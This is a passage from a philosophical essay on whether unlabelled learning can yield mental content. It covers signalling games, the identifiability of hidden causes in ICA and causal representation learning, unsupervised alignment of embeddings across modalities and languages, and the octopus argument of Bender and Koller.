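Coelho Mollo (2015), who likes the general approach, argues in *Being clear on content* that cognitive scientists rely on a kind of content that needn't involve beliefs or desires, and that Hutto and Satne's proposal has no place for it. Hutto and Myin would answer that scientists can do without it. This answer is hard to assess in general, because it depends on whether each explanation still works when we replace "represents" with something weaker.

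### Korbak's countercharge

In the second half of his paper, Korbak argues that the bootstrapping objection also applies to Hutto and Myin, who raised it, because their own account of how content emerges assumes an equivalent bootstrapping.

At some point in the past, there were groups of people or their ancestors whose minds had no content and who had no practices that could supply it. Later, some groups could say true and false things. A practice consists of what its participants do, so adding more participants whose minds lack content doesn't obviously help. If these groups could acquire content by adjusting to each other, we need a reason why a brain couldn't acquire it by adjusting to its input.

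Others have made similar points without defending predictive processing. *The primacy of skilled intentionality* (2015) asks how humans acquired the tendency to conform that is supposed to start practices. In *Radical Enactivism and the Neo-Pragmatist Problem of the Origins of Content*, Heras-Escribano (2025) says that the move from directedness to content is "simply assumed, not explained", but he wants to repair the account by drawing on Gibson's psychology and a different view of social norms.

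Hutto and Myin have answered an earlier version of the charge, that the hard problem of content is a "universal acid" destroying their own theory along with everyone else's. They reply that whether a problem can be solved may depend on the resources available. Their rivals allow themselves only covariance, structural correspondence and biological function, while Hutto and Myin also draw on anthropology, developmental psychology and other sciences.

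This is a fair point about the logic of the objection, but it isn't yet an explanation. Anthropologists can describe how people came to use tokens, but someone still has to say which part of that process turned directedness into content. Hutto and Myin present their account as a sketch. *A Two-Step Theory of the Evolution of Human Thinking* takes up a proposal, developed by Michael Tomasello, that gives a leading role to an unusual human tendency to cooperate. This might explain why humans have practices and chimpanzees mostly don't, but it doesn't explain how cooperation produces standards of truth.

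### How a code can emerge

Korbak illustrates his case with the philosopher Brian Skyrms's work on signalling games. David Lewis introduced these games in *Convention* (1969) to show how words could get their meanings by convention without people already having a language in which to agree on them. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, point out that Lewis's players were rational and already had beliefs about each other, so his model couldn't explain where content comes from. Skyrms showed that natural selection or simple trial and error could replace the players' reasoning.

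Suppose two animals live among eagles and leopards. One, the sender, can see which predator is coming and can chirp or cough. The other, the receiver, can't see the predator but hears the call and either dives under a bush or climbs a tree. The bush is safe from eagles and the tree from leopards. Both animals benefit if the receiver chooses the refuge that is safe from that predator.

In *Naturalizing Natural Salience*, VanDrunen and Herrmann describe a common way to model the learning with urns. The sender has an urn for each predator, and each urn starts with one "chirp" ball and one "cough" ball. The receiver has an urn for each call, and each starts with one "bush" ball and one "tree" ball. Each animal draws a ball at random from the relevant urn, performs the action named on it and puts the ball back. After a success, each adds another ball of the kind it drew. After a failure, nothing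 changes.

At first the animals succeed half the time. Suppose that an eagle comes, the sender chirps and the receiver dives under the bush. The eagle urn now has two "chirp" balls and one "cough", and the chirp urn has two "bush" balls and one "tree". The probability of success with the next eagle is

(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18, or about 0.61

The first term is for a chirp and the second is for a cough. With a leopard the probability falls to 5/12, or about 0.42, because a chirp now tends to send the receiver under the bush. But that tendency helps the code to form. When the animals escape a leopard, the call is a cough in 60% of cases, so coughing at leopards will usually grow faster than chirping at them.

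| Successes so far | Eagle | Leopard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| one eagle–chirp–bush | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| one of these and one leopard–cough–tree | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| ten of each | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| a hundred of each | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The last two rows assume that no other combination ever succeeds, so the numbers are tidier than those from a real run would be. If the first success had come from coughing at an eagle, the opposite code would probably have developed and worked just as well. This is why Lewis calls the result a convention. Mathematicians have proved that when the two predators are equally common, the players end up with one code or the other with probability one.

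With more predators, the animals can get stuck. If there are also snakes, a third call and a third act, the sender might use one call for both eagles and snakes and the other two for leopards. If the receiver always responds to the shared call as if it meant an eagle, the animals succeed two times out of three, and neither can do better by changing alone.

In the model, the receiver pays attention to calls from the start. VanDrunen and Herrmann also describe "attention games", in which an extra urn determines whether the receiver responds to the sender or to something irrelevant, such as the wind. Success adds a ball to this urn too, and the receiver can learn to listen while the two animals are still developing their code.

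After ten successes of each kind, a leopard still has one chance in twelve of making the sender chirp. We can call the leopard chirp an error, as Dretske could with the cows, because successes with eagles led the receiver to respond to chirps by going under the bush. Planer and Godfrey-Smith note that this is close to Millikan's theory. Like the bee's dance, the chirp is both a report and an instruction. Lewis thought that we can distinguish the two when one side has more discretion than the other. If the receiver could choose among several responses to an eagle, the chirp would be more of a report.

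### Does the game support unlabelled learning?

Nobody tells the receiver what a chirp means, so in one sense the animals learn without labels. But they get a reward when their acts fit the situation, which makes this reinforcement learning. The chirps get their content from the way these consequences correct the animals' behavior.

*Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication* (2025) goes further and argues that such feedback is already a form of communication, since being eaten shows an animal its mistake at least as forcefully as pointing would. I think the paper is right about how much the animals depend on feedback, but the feedback doesn't need to have content, because the balls go into the urns after a success whether or not anyone understands why.

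In the paper's alternative, learners pick up which signals and meanings occur together, without feedback. Suppose our receiver sometimes sees the predator as well as hearing the call. If the sender already chirps a little more often at eagles than at leopards, the receiver can learn the connection from these occasions alone. This is closer to what Korbak needs. However, it works only if the sender starts with some bias, because the receiver can't learn anything from a sender that chirps equally at both predators. The receiver must also already be able to tell eagles from leopards, so this explains how a call gets attached to a distinction better than it explains how the receiver came to represent eagles.

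We can also turn the game into unlabelled learning by changing the receiver's task. The sender sees a picture of a predator and sends a code, which the receiver uses to draw a copy. Both adjust to make the copy closer to the original. The players are now the encoder and decoder of an autoencoder. Because they share one loss, they correspond to players with identical preferences. Planer and Godfrey-Smith report a computer search of hundreds of thousands of three-state games, which found that players with more similar preferences can generally sustain more informative signals.

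This version shows that a code can emerge without predators or food. But it brings back the problem of fakes. In the original game, a chirp at a cardboard eagle is a false alarm, while in the copying game, a good picture of the cardboard eagle is a complete success.

The game therefore supports half of Korbak's argument well. It shows how two players with no beliefs or prior code could develop signals that we can at least naturally call correct or incorrect. If these signals have content, then content can arise where there was none, and the bootstrapping objection fails in its general form. But the game doesn't show that prediction is enough to produce content about eagles.

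### What enactivists can say about the game

Hutto and Myin can deny that a chirp has content. They can say that the animals respond to each other usefully, with ur-intentionality on both sides, but that neither has yet asserted anything. The receiver climbs trees less often than it should, but it doesn't treat the leopard chirp as false.

It is hard to say what we would have to add. Suppose the animals start to punish a sender that chirps at leopards. If punishment is just another consequence that changes what the sender does, we could model it with more balls in the urns, and a form of reinforcement would produce content after all. If punishment only counts when the punisher means something like "that was false", the practice requires content before it can supply any. Enactivists need something between these, such as a stage at which members of a group correct each other in ways that gradually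 become criticism.

Hutto and Satne (2017), in *Continuity skepticism in doubt*, think such a story is possible. They sketch how content could originate without a gap in evolution, even though the result is a new kind of cognition. Radical enactivists call this change a "kink". *Keeping cognition kinky* argues that the change needs a special explanation and can't just be an elaboration of what came before. A kink without a gap is coherent, since water also heats gradually and then boils. But a defender of unlabelled learning could say that a network that starts with random settings also changes gradually and ends up with a new kind of cognition.

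Some enactivists deny that practices with content differ in kind from action. Danièle Moyal-Sharrock argues in *From Deed to Word* that these practices are only a further extension of action. Van den Herik (2014), in *Why Radical Enactivism is not Radical Enough*, goes further and argues that even language isn't representational. On his view, people use words mainly to coordinate what they do, relying on gestures, tone of voice and their history with one another.

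Van den Herik's position avoids Korbak's charge, because if nothing has content, nobody has to explain how content began. It would also make the signalling game a good model of language, since the animals do little except coordinate. But we would then need another account of what goes wrong when someone says that the kettle has boiled and it hasn't. Failed coordination can't always be the explanation, because the speaker might be alone.

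## Whether unlabelled data determine the structure of the world

The learner in the nine-room building had an easy task because each room had its own tone, so the order of the tones revealed which rooms were connected by doors. In a photograph of a horse, the brightness of a single pixel depends on the horse, the light, the weather and the camera. A learner has to separate these causes before the relations among its states can match the relations among the causes. If the same photographs fit several accounts of their causes, learning to predict the photographs won't show which account is right, and the argument from learned structure to content lacks support for its first step.

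Statisticians call this the problem of identifiability. Let z stand for the hidden causes, or latent variables, and x for what the learner observes, with

x = g(z)

The function g turns causes z into observations x, as a camera turns a field into pixels. The learner gets many values of x but never sees z or g. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if different settings of its parameters always produce different distributions of observations. In one of their examples, a computer simulates a coin toss by drawing a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reporting heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same chance of heads as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation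 of 4. Because the problem is in the model, neither more tosses nor a better learning method could tell these two settings apart.

Some differences are harmless. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives the usual standard, on which each learned variable ẑⱼ must be an invertible function of exactly one true variable:

ẑⱼ = ψⱼ(z_π(j))

Here π reorders the variables and ψⱼ changes the scale, so a learner may list temperature second instead of first and measure it in Fahrenheit. Under a weaker standard, the learner only has to separate blocks of variables, so it could separate the horse from the weather while still mixing up the horse's size and its distance.

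### Two lamps and two sensors

Suppose two lamps flicker in a room. Let z₁ and z₂ be the amounts by which each is brighter or dimmer than its average, and let them be independent standard normal variables, with variance 1. Two light sensors, each nearer to one lamp, give the readings

x₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₁ + 2z₂

Each reading has variance 5, and their covariance is 4.

Now take a rival account, on which the hidden causes are

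u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u₁ and u₂ each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly normal variables with no covariance are independent, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard normals. On this account the sensors read (3u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (3u₁ − u₂)/√2, again with variances of 5 and a covariance of 4. Variances and covariances fully determine a normal distribution with mean zero, so the two accounts give every possible pattern in the readings the same probability. A plot of z₁ against z₂ is a round cloud of points, which looks the same however we turn the axes.

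Then somebody turns a knob on the first lamp, which raises the variance of z₁ to 4.

| | Variances and covariance of z₁, z₂ | Variances and covariance of u₁, u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 1 and 0 | 1, 1 and 0 |
| After | 4, 1 and 0 | 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5 |

The readings now have variances of 17 and 8 and a covariance of 10, and both accounts still fit them. But on the rival account both causes changed at the same moment and became correlated, while on the original account only one cause changed. A learner that assumes interventions are local can therefore reject the rival. If we turn the axes by an angle θ, the covariance between the causes has size 1.5 × sin 2θ, which is zero only when θ is a multiple of a right angle. The learner can therefore reject every other rotation except those, which only swap the lamps or reverse signs.

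The rival description is also true of the room. Apart from a constant factor, u₁ is the two lamps' combined brightness, a real quantity, so a learner whose state follows u₁ has divided the room up differently rather than made a mistake about the first lamp. For some structural theories this hardly matters. Rotation leaves the distance between any two points unchanged, so a theory that bases content on the similarities among a learner's overall states gives the same result either way. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) mentions work by Syrota and colleagues on relations that remain identifiable when the coordinates do not. The difference matters a great deal, though, to anyone who wants a single unit to mean *first lamp*, and to a learner that needs to predict what will happen when someone unplugs that lamp.

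### How far independence goes

The ambiguity in the lamp example arises because the brightnesses are normally distributed. If each lamp were instead equally likely to have any brightness within its range, the points would form a square, and we could see which way it was turned. The diagonal coordinates u₁ and u₂ would no longer be independent, because when u₁ is at its maximum, both lamps must be at full brightness, so u₂ must be zero.

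Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for the independent causes of a set of mixed signals. Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that the observations determine the causes, up to order and scale, if the mixing is linear and invertible and at most one of the independent causes is normally distributed. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) derives this theorem from a more general result. The learner needs no labels, interventions or information about time. Hyvärinen and colleagues use the central limit theorem to explain why this works. A sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to normal than the variables themselves, so a learner can undo the mixing by looking for the combinations of signals that are furthest from normal. Neuroscientists use ICA to separate sources of activity in the brain.

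This result is encouraging for the structural argument, but cameras don't mix their causes linearly, and without linearity, independence does very little to identify the causes. Georges Darmois showed why in 1952. Suppose our data are people's heights and weights, which are correlated. We can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is independent of height, and we can recover the weight from the two together, so height and "percentile for height" would qualify as the independent causes of the data. We could equally have started with weight, or with any smooth mixture of the two. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this consequence absurd, since judging by independence alone, any observed variable could be one of the hidden causes.

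Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised the construction in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999). If nothing restricts the mixing function, there are always infinitely many solutions, and they differ by much more than order and scale. But they also found that the solution is unique up to a rotation if there are two causes, the mixing function preserves angles, and some further assumptions hold.

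Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version aimed at deep learning. A representation is "disentangled" if a change in one true cause changes only one part of it. They showed that any two or more independent causes whose distribution has a density can be scrambled in infinitely many ways so that every scrambled variable depends on all of the originals, but the set has the same distribution as before. A generator that unscrambles the variables and then applies the original generator g produces the same distribution of data. So if a network's states are disentangled on one account of the data, they are thoroughly entangled on another, and nothing in the data favours either account.

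Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks, using six methods and seven collections of simple images whose true causes they knew. A network's random starting point and tuning seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no way to pick out the good networks without using the true causes as labels. Their networks were small by today's standards, but the theorem doesn't depend on network size or the amount of data.

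The theorem depends on allowing arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that it ignores any structure that real generating processes have, so some networks may naturally find the true causes. So a learner needs assumptions that happen to suit its world. A defender of unlabelled learning can accept this if the assumptions are modest and true of the world.

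### What time and context add

One modest assumption is that the causes behave differently at different times while the mixing stays the same. Suppose the learner has sensor readings from a morning, when both lamps had variance 1, and from an afternoon, when the first lamp had variance 4. The lamps are normal again, and g can now be as convoluted as we like, as long as it is smooth and invertible. For any reading x, we can ask how much more common it was in the afternoon than in the morning:

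log [ p_afternoon(x) / p_morning(x) ] = (3/8)z₁² − log 2

The function g cancels out of the ratio, because at any given reading it stretches or squeezes both distributions by the same amount. A reading that came from z₁ = 2, for example, is about 2.2 times as common in the afternoon. The learner can estimate the ratio from its readings, so it can recover z₁² without working out g. But it can't recover the sign, so it can't tell whether the lamp was brighter or dimmer than average.

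An easy way to learn the ratio is to train a network to guess which part of the day a reading came from. This is a form of contrastive learning, in which a network learns by telling groups of data apart. Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka used the same cancellation in a 2016 proof, which Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch. The proof assumes independent causes, known time segments, more segments than causes, and enough variation between segments. Later theorems replace the segment number with any other observed variable that changes how the causes are distributed, such as the country the data came from.

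Time can help even when the data are not divided into segments. If the lamps are independent, the first lamp's brightness now is also unrelated to the second lamp's brightness one or ten seconds ago. Each delay adds a condition that a rival account must meet. Darmois's construction ignores the order of the observations, so it meets only the condition for a delay of zero. Hyvärinen and Morioka proved in 2017 that sufficiently strong dependence over time, together with a suitable departure from the normal distribution, identifies each cause up to order and a change of scale. A network that learns from video therefore has an advantage over one that learns from unordered photographs.

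*Beyond ICA* (Pengzhou Wu, 2026; not the Wu who discusses statistical encodings) proves a theorem that needs no times or segments. It assumes that the hidden causes fall into clusters, each with a normal distribution, and that g consists of finitely many pieces, each linear apart from a shift. Many neural networks compute functions of this kind. The theorem also requires that no stretching, turning or shifting of the hidden causes maps the clusters onto themselves, which excludes our round cloud. Every piece of g must have a boundary in the observations where it alone switches on or off, and no two combinations of a cluster and a piece may produce the same normal distribution. Under these conditions, the observations determine both the distribution of the causes and g, up to one overall stretch, turn and shift. The lamps may still be mixed together, but if the causes vary independently within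 each cluster, only their order, scale and starting point remain undetermined.

Similar results exist for text. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) concludes that, under certain assumptions, next-token prediction can recover the hidden concepts behind a text up to a class of equivalent solutions. This helps Korbak, whose examples were language models. But the analysis assumes that hidden concepts generate the words. It shows that a predictor can find such concepts if they exist, but it doesn't show that English has them.

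### When the causes affect one another

So far, we have mostly assumed that the hidden causes are independent. But one cause can affect another, as the weather affects the horse. Causal representation learning is the attempt to recover hidden causes together with their influences on one another.

This makes the lamp example harder again. A new rival account sets w₁ = z₁ and w₂ = z₁ + z₂, so that the first cause raises the second. The sensors then read w₁ + w₂ and 2w₂ − w₁, the same readings as before. When someone turns the knob on the first lamp, w₁ becomes more variable, and so does w₂, but only because it depends on w₁. The rule that produces w₂ hasn't changed, so the change is as local on this account as on the true one. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the same kind.

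A second knob can rule out the rival account. Suppose it raises the variance of the second lamp, and the learner assumes that interventions are *perfect*, meaning that they cut a variable off from its usual causes. On the rival account, w₂ should now be unrelated to w₁. But w₂ still contains z₁, so the two have a covariance of 1, and the rival fails. If the learner allowed an intervention to leave the old influence in place, the rival would still fit the data. Squires and colleagues prove that, for linear systems, one perfect intervention on each hidden cause is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary.

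Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, drop the assumption of linearity. They say that the causes cannot be recovered from a single set of independent observations, partly because one can always replace causes that influence one another with the independent sources of noise behind them. Interventions can make recovery possible, even if the learner doesn't know which variable each one changed. The learner must still know the number of hidden causes, and g must be smooth and invertible. For two causes, the theorem also excludes cases in which the altered and unaltered distributions match in a finely tuned way.

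Requiring one intervention per cause would be demanding in a world with thousands of causes. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, show that far fewer can suffice if each intervention changes several causes at once. For any two causes, one intervention must change the first without the second, and another must change the second without the first. Four interventions meet this condition for six causes if each cause is changed by a different pair of them, and eight meet it for seventy if each cause is changed by a different set of four.

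| Theorem | Influences among causes | Mixing | Data, besides the assumptions above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | linear | linear | undisturbed data, and one perfect intervention on each cause |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two causes | any form | smooth, invertible | undisturbed data, and one perfect intervention on each cause |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | any form | smooth, invertible | two different perfect interventions on each cause |
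| Lee and colleagues | linear | linear | undisturbed data, about log d situations for d causes, and noise that changes by a different ratio for each cause |

*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) surveys other theorems that replace one assumption with another, for instance by allowing nonlinear mixing when the influences among the causes are linear and the noise is normally distributed. Most work concerns what a learner could recover from unlimited data, and *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) acknowledges that its own theorem does too. Lee and colleagues are unusual in also giving guarantees for a limited number of observations.

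### Whose interventions?

In these theorems, interventions settle the causes that passive data leave open, but the learner can watch the interventions instead of making them. The theorems therefore don't support the view that content needs bodily action. Our calculation would have been the same if a technician or a loose wire had turned the knob while the learner watched through a fixed camera. Von Kügelgen and colleagues allow the different situations to come from different experiments, or from broader changes in climate or over time.

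The watcher needs the right changes to happen but has no control over whether they do. If nobody ever touches the second lamp, the watcher may never rule out the account with w₁ and w₂. The changes must also come from outside the system. If someone turns the first lamp up whenever the second one dims, the first lamp depends on the second, so this isn't an intervention in the required sense. A watcher who treats it as one will draw the wrong conclusion. A learner that acts for itself can choose what to change and has a record of its own commands, so it may more easily tell an intervention from a coincidence. Experiments have to settle how large this practical advantage is.

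So the theorems count against the claim that a learner must have a body to discover the causes of its input. They also make it harder to defend the claim that any large enough collection of photographs is sufficient.

### Is this supervision under another name?

Every positive result here relies on an assumption that the learner didn't get from its data. A critic can say that these assumptions are a form of supervision. The blog post *The illusion of unsupervised learning* goes further and argues that all learning is supervised, because supervision is anything that steers a model in a particular direction. On this view, the choice of data, the type of model and the learning algorithm all count, and evolution supervises human learning. The field's own vocabulary gives the critic some support. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that the extra variables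 that make nonlinear ICA possible are also called "labels".

If everything that steers learning counts as supervision, though, the word no longer distinguishes a child who hears "that's a horse" from a child who can see but is told nothing. Labels identify particular inputs for the learner, and most assumptions don't. An image network designed to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in a picture has a built-in assumption about space, but that assumption applies equally to horses and teapots and doesn't distinguish them. The time of day isn't a label in this sense either, even when a network learns to guess it, because it identifies when a reading occurred and not what caused it.

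Unlabelled data can still reflect human choices. Photographers tend to put animals in the middle of the frame and discard blurred shots, so a collection of photographs is partly selected by what people find interesting. This selection makes learning easier and may affect which regularities a network finds, even though nobody has labelled the pictures. We could test how much it matters by training a network on footage from a camera that nobody aims.

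The critic has a stronger case with image augmentation. Engineers often make two altered copies of a photograph, for example by cropping one and changing the colours of the other, and train a network to respond to both in the same way. Lee and colleagues count such alterations as interventions on the hidden causes. But the engineers have decided that colour doesn't matter, and a network that learns to ignore it will struggle to tell a ripe tomato from an unripe one. Even without the word "tomato", the training relies on a judgement that the two copies are the same, and that judgement isn't in the photographs. I think we should concede that this is a weak form of labelling. The defender's best answer is that similar pairs occur naturally. When a cloud passes over a field, the colours of a horse change from one second to the next while the horse stays where it is, so a learner that assumes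 things tend to persist can get much of the same information from video.

Another reply is that the assumptions help to explain how a learner came to have one structure rather than another, but it doesn't follow that the structure gets its meaning from whoever chose the assumptions. Someone who holds that content depends only on the learner's structure can say that a network which reached the true causes by luck would represent them just as well.

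However, two learners with the same data but different assumptions can learn different structures, so the data alone don't determine what either represents. In animals, the assumptions presumably come from natural selection, which kept the ones that helped. A defender who explains why brains tend to find the right structure will therefore have to mention the history that teleosemantics relies on, even if only to explain learning.

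### Recovering a variable and representing it

Suppose all the assumptions hold and a learner has a state that is an invertible function of the first lamp's brightness. Newman's objection, that even the right structure needs something to make it about one thing and not another, still applies to this structure considered by itself. The causal link from the lamp to the sensors would partly answer the objection. But some ambiguities that are harmless in the theorems matter for content. If the scale is open, a reading of 1.3 on the learner's internal scale doesn't by itself represent any particular brightness, and if the sign is open too, it doesn't represent the lamp as bright or as dim. Something else has to settle the scale and sign, such as what the rest of the system does when the state goes up.

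A person who inspects the learner from outside can't settle the matter by finding a state that seems to make sense, because the rival learner's state for "total brightness" would seem to make sense too. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that features extracted from a trained network can be interpretable without being unique or identifiable.

Many of the theorems also assume that each observation has only one possible set of causes. A photograph of a good horse statue may be identical to a photograph of a horse, so the assumption fails in the same case that was a problem for prediction as a source of content. Pengzhou Wu's theorem is more helpful because it allows several causes to produce the same observation. A learner could then recover how probable each cause is given an observation, but not which cause produced it. This at least allows for error,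 since the learner might wrongly treat the likelier cause as the actual one.

When recovery is perfect, the learner's state follows the lamp exactly, as Colleen's spots follow measles, and can never be inaccurate. An error is possible only when the theorem's assumptions fail. Suppose a moth settles on one of the sensors. The reading drops, and the learner's state changes as it would have if the first lamp had dimmed. The theorem no longer applies, because it assumes that x = g(z). It therefore gives us no reason to say, as we would like to, that the state is wrong about the lamp rather than right about the light reaching the sensors.

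## Whether matching structures shows shared reference

Suppose two learners explore the nine-room building separately, one by sound and the other by smell. The layout has no symmetry, so we could work out which tone goes with which smell by comparing the learners' maps, without observing a tone and a smell in the same room. If structure fixes reference, we should be able to do the same with a network trained only on text and another trained only on pictures. We could match the state for the word "horse" with the state for pictures of horses, even though neither network was trained on captioned photographs.

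Unsupervised alignment matches the items of two systems using only the relations within each system, without any known pairs to start from. It lets us test a prediction of the claim about structure.

### Matching words to pictures without captions

The first step is to calculate how similar the items in each system are to one another. Suppose a text network has states for "horse", "cow" and "saddle", and an image network has sorted its pictures into three unlabeled groups, P, Q and R.

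| Words | Similarity | Pictures | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse–cow | 0.8 | P–Q | 0.7 |
| horse–saddle | 0.6 | P–R | 0.5 |
| cow–saddle | 0.2 | Q–R | 0.1 |

Next, we check how well the two sets of similarities agree under each possible assignment of picture groups to words. A common measure is Spearman's correlation, ρ, which compares only the rank order of the numbers. With three numbers on each side, ρ = 1 − Σd²/4, where d is the difference between the ranks of two corresponding numbers.

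| horse | cow | saddle | Picture similarities, in the order of the word pairs | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q | R | 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 | 1 |
| P | R | Q | 0.5, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Q | P | R | 0.7, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Q | R | P | 0.1, 0.7, 0.5 | −0.5 |
| R | P | Q | 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 | −0.5 |
| R | Q | P | 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 | −1 |

The last step is to choose the assignment with the highest score, which here makes P the horses, Q the cows and R the saddles. This could go wrong if the collection had few pictures of horses wearing saddles, because the similarity of P and R might then be only 0.05. The correct assignment would score 0.5, and the one that swaps horses and cows would score 1.

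Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, measured how often real data mislead in this way. Their text vectors came from a web collection of 840 billion words and word fragments. They built picture and sound vectors by counting which things appear together in about 9 million photographs and 2 million ten-second sound clips. Because they knew the correct assignment, they could introduce errors deliberately, and they sampled up to 10,000 assignments for each number of errors. They checked whether assignments with more correct pairs had higher scores.

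They did. Across the samples, the correlation between accuracy and score was 0.99 for text and pictures, and 0.92 for sound with either of the others. These aren't success rates. A correlation of 0.99 means that the score is a very good guide to how many pairs are correct. The guide gets better as the systems get larger:

| Concepts matched between text and pictures | Correlation of accuracy with score |
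|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.98 |

Each new concept helps to identify the others, much as the side room and the corridor helped to identify the rooms in the ring, whereas a learner that uses labels needs more examples for every concept it adds. Adding a third system helps too. Roads and Love use a measure called alignment strength, which is 1 if no wrong assignment beats the correct one and 0 if they all do. For ten concepts, it rose from 0.50 with text and pictures to 0.61 when sound was added. It was also higher for the words that children learn earliest than for random sets of words, which might be part of the reason children learn those words first.

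The score distinguishes between groups of things much better than between items within a group. Swapping two items from the same group, such as a pear and an apple, lowered it by 0.16% on average, while swapping items from different groups, such as a pear and a violin, lowered it by 1.31%. Even with 59 concepts, the alignment strength for text and pictures was 0.945, which suggests that around one in eighteen of the wrong assignments in the sample scored higher than the correct one. A program that looked for the highest score could easily choose one of these.

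Roads and Love left such a search to future work. For 300 concepts, the number of possible assignments has 615 digits. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe a later search by Schnaus and colleagues. With ten categories there are only about 3.6 million assignments, so they could check every one, and in the best case they matched all ten categories correctly. They also used a faster method to classify a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, and it got 51.1% right, compared with 10% for guessing.

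A more serious limitation is that most of Roads and Love's picture vectors came from photographs in which people or programs had already identified the objects, such as horses and saddles. The picture system was therefore already divided into the same concepts as the text, and only the names were missing. Roads and Love repeated the test with a network that had learned from pixels without labels, and the alignment strength was still fairly high. But they chose one picture from each category of a labelled collection, so people had still decided what the items were. An infant has to pick out horses from everything else in view before she can match them with a word.

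### Dictionaries without translations

A larger test compares two languages. Suppose we train word vectors on English text and, separately, on Spanish text that isn't a translation of it. Each language gives us a cloud of points. If the clouds have nearly the same shape, we can rotate one onto the other so that each English word lands near its Spanish translation, and then use the nearby pairs as a dictionary.

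Ramidi and Scharp explain how Lample and colleagues found the rotation. A network called the discriminator learns to distinguish Spanish vectors from rotated English ones, while the program adjusts the rotation to make this harder. When the discriminator can no longer distinguish them, the clouds roughly overlap. The program then takes its most reliable matches as a provisional dictionary and calculates the rotation that brings these pairs closest together. For English with Spanish and English with Italian, the resulting dictionaries were at least as good as those from methods that start with known translations.

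The method had known failures. In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, some words are near many others by chance, so the program repeatedly selects them as translations. Lample and colleagues reduced this problem by lowering the scores of matches in crowded regions. Training against a discriminator was also unreliable, particularly for languages as different as English and Finnish. Artetxe and colleagues got better results there by starting from each word's list of similarities, sorted from highest to lowest, and looking for a word in the other language with a similar list.

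*Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?* (Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard, 2018) suggests that two sets of vectors, or "embeddings", for the same language can be hard to align just because different programs produced them. We wouldn't conclude from this that "horse" refers to different things in the two sets. A failed alignment is therefore weak evidence of a difference in reference, since the search method or some irrelevant feature of the vectors may have caused the failure.

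Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) extended the approach from single words to whole passages. Many programs turn a passage of text into a vector, and each has its own vector space. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate vectors from one program's space into another's. It does this without pairs of vectors for the same passage, and without access to the original text or the program that produced the vectors. It translates through a shared intermediate space and uses discriminators to check that the results look like real vectors in the target space. A vector translated to the other space and back should also end up where it started, which rules out many translations that would pass the discriminators but mix up the passages.

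According to Ramidi and Scharp, the translated vectors had cosine similarities of up to about 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 would be perfect. Jha and colleagues could also recover facts and some of the wording of the original passages from the translated vectors. This is impressive because it means that very little of what the vectors encode can depend on the program that made them. But both spaces hold vectors for text, so the result connects records of text with each other rather than with the world.

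### The octopus and the photographs

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known argument that text can't supply this connection. They imagine two people, each alone on an island, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and, over time, learns to predict what each person will reply. Then it cuts the cable and answers one of them in the other's place. Bender and Koller think it might manage small talk but wouldn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, and would fail if asked for help building a coconut catapult or escaping from a bear.

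In a second version, they imagine a network that learns from English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing connecting the two. They claim it couldn't answer a question such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

Alignment is a good reply to the second version. A network trained on enough text and enough photographs might match its word states with its picture states, then use the match to pick out the photographs of dogs. Experiments so far show this only on a small scale or with some supervision. For example, Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, cites work by Li and colleagues that aligned vision and language models with very little supervision. But the evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that text and unpaired photographs *couldn't* be connected.

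The first version is harder, because the octopus has only one system. Søgaard argues that a language model has learned something about reference even so. Inferential semantics, in his terms, concerns the relations between expressions, such as the fact that someone who buys a car buys a vehicle. Referential semantics concerns the relation between expressions and the world. His argument is this:

1. If language models had learned only syntax or inferential semantics, nobody could extract a bilingual dictionary from them without translations.
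2. People can extract such dictionaries.
3. So language models have learned more than syntax and inferential semantics.

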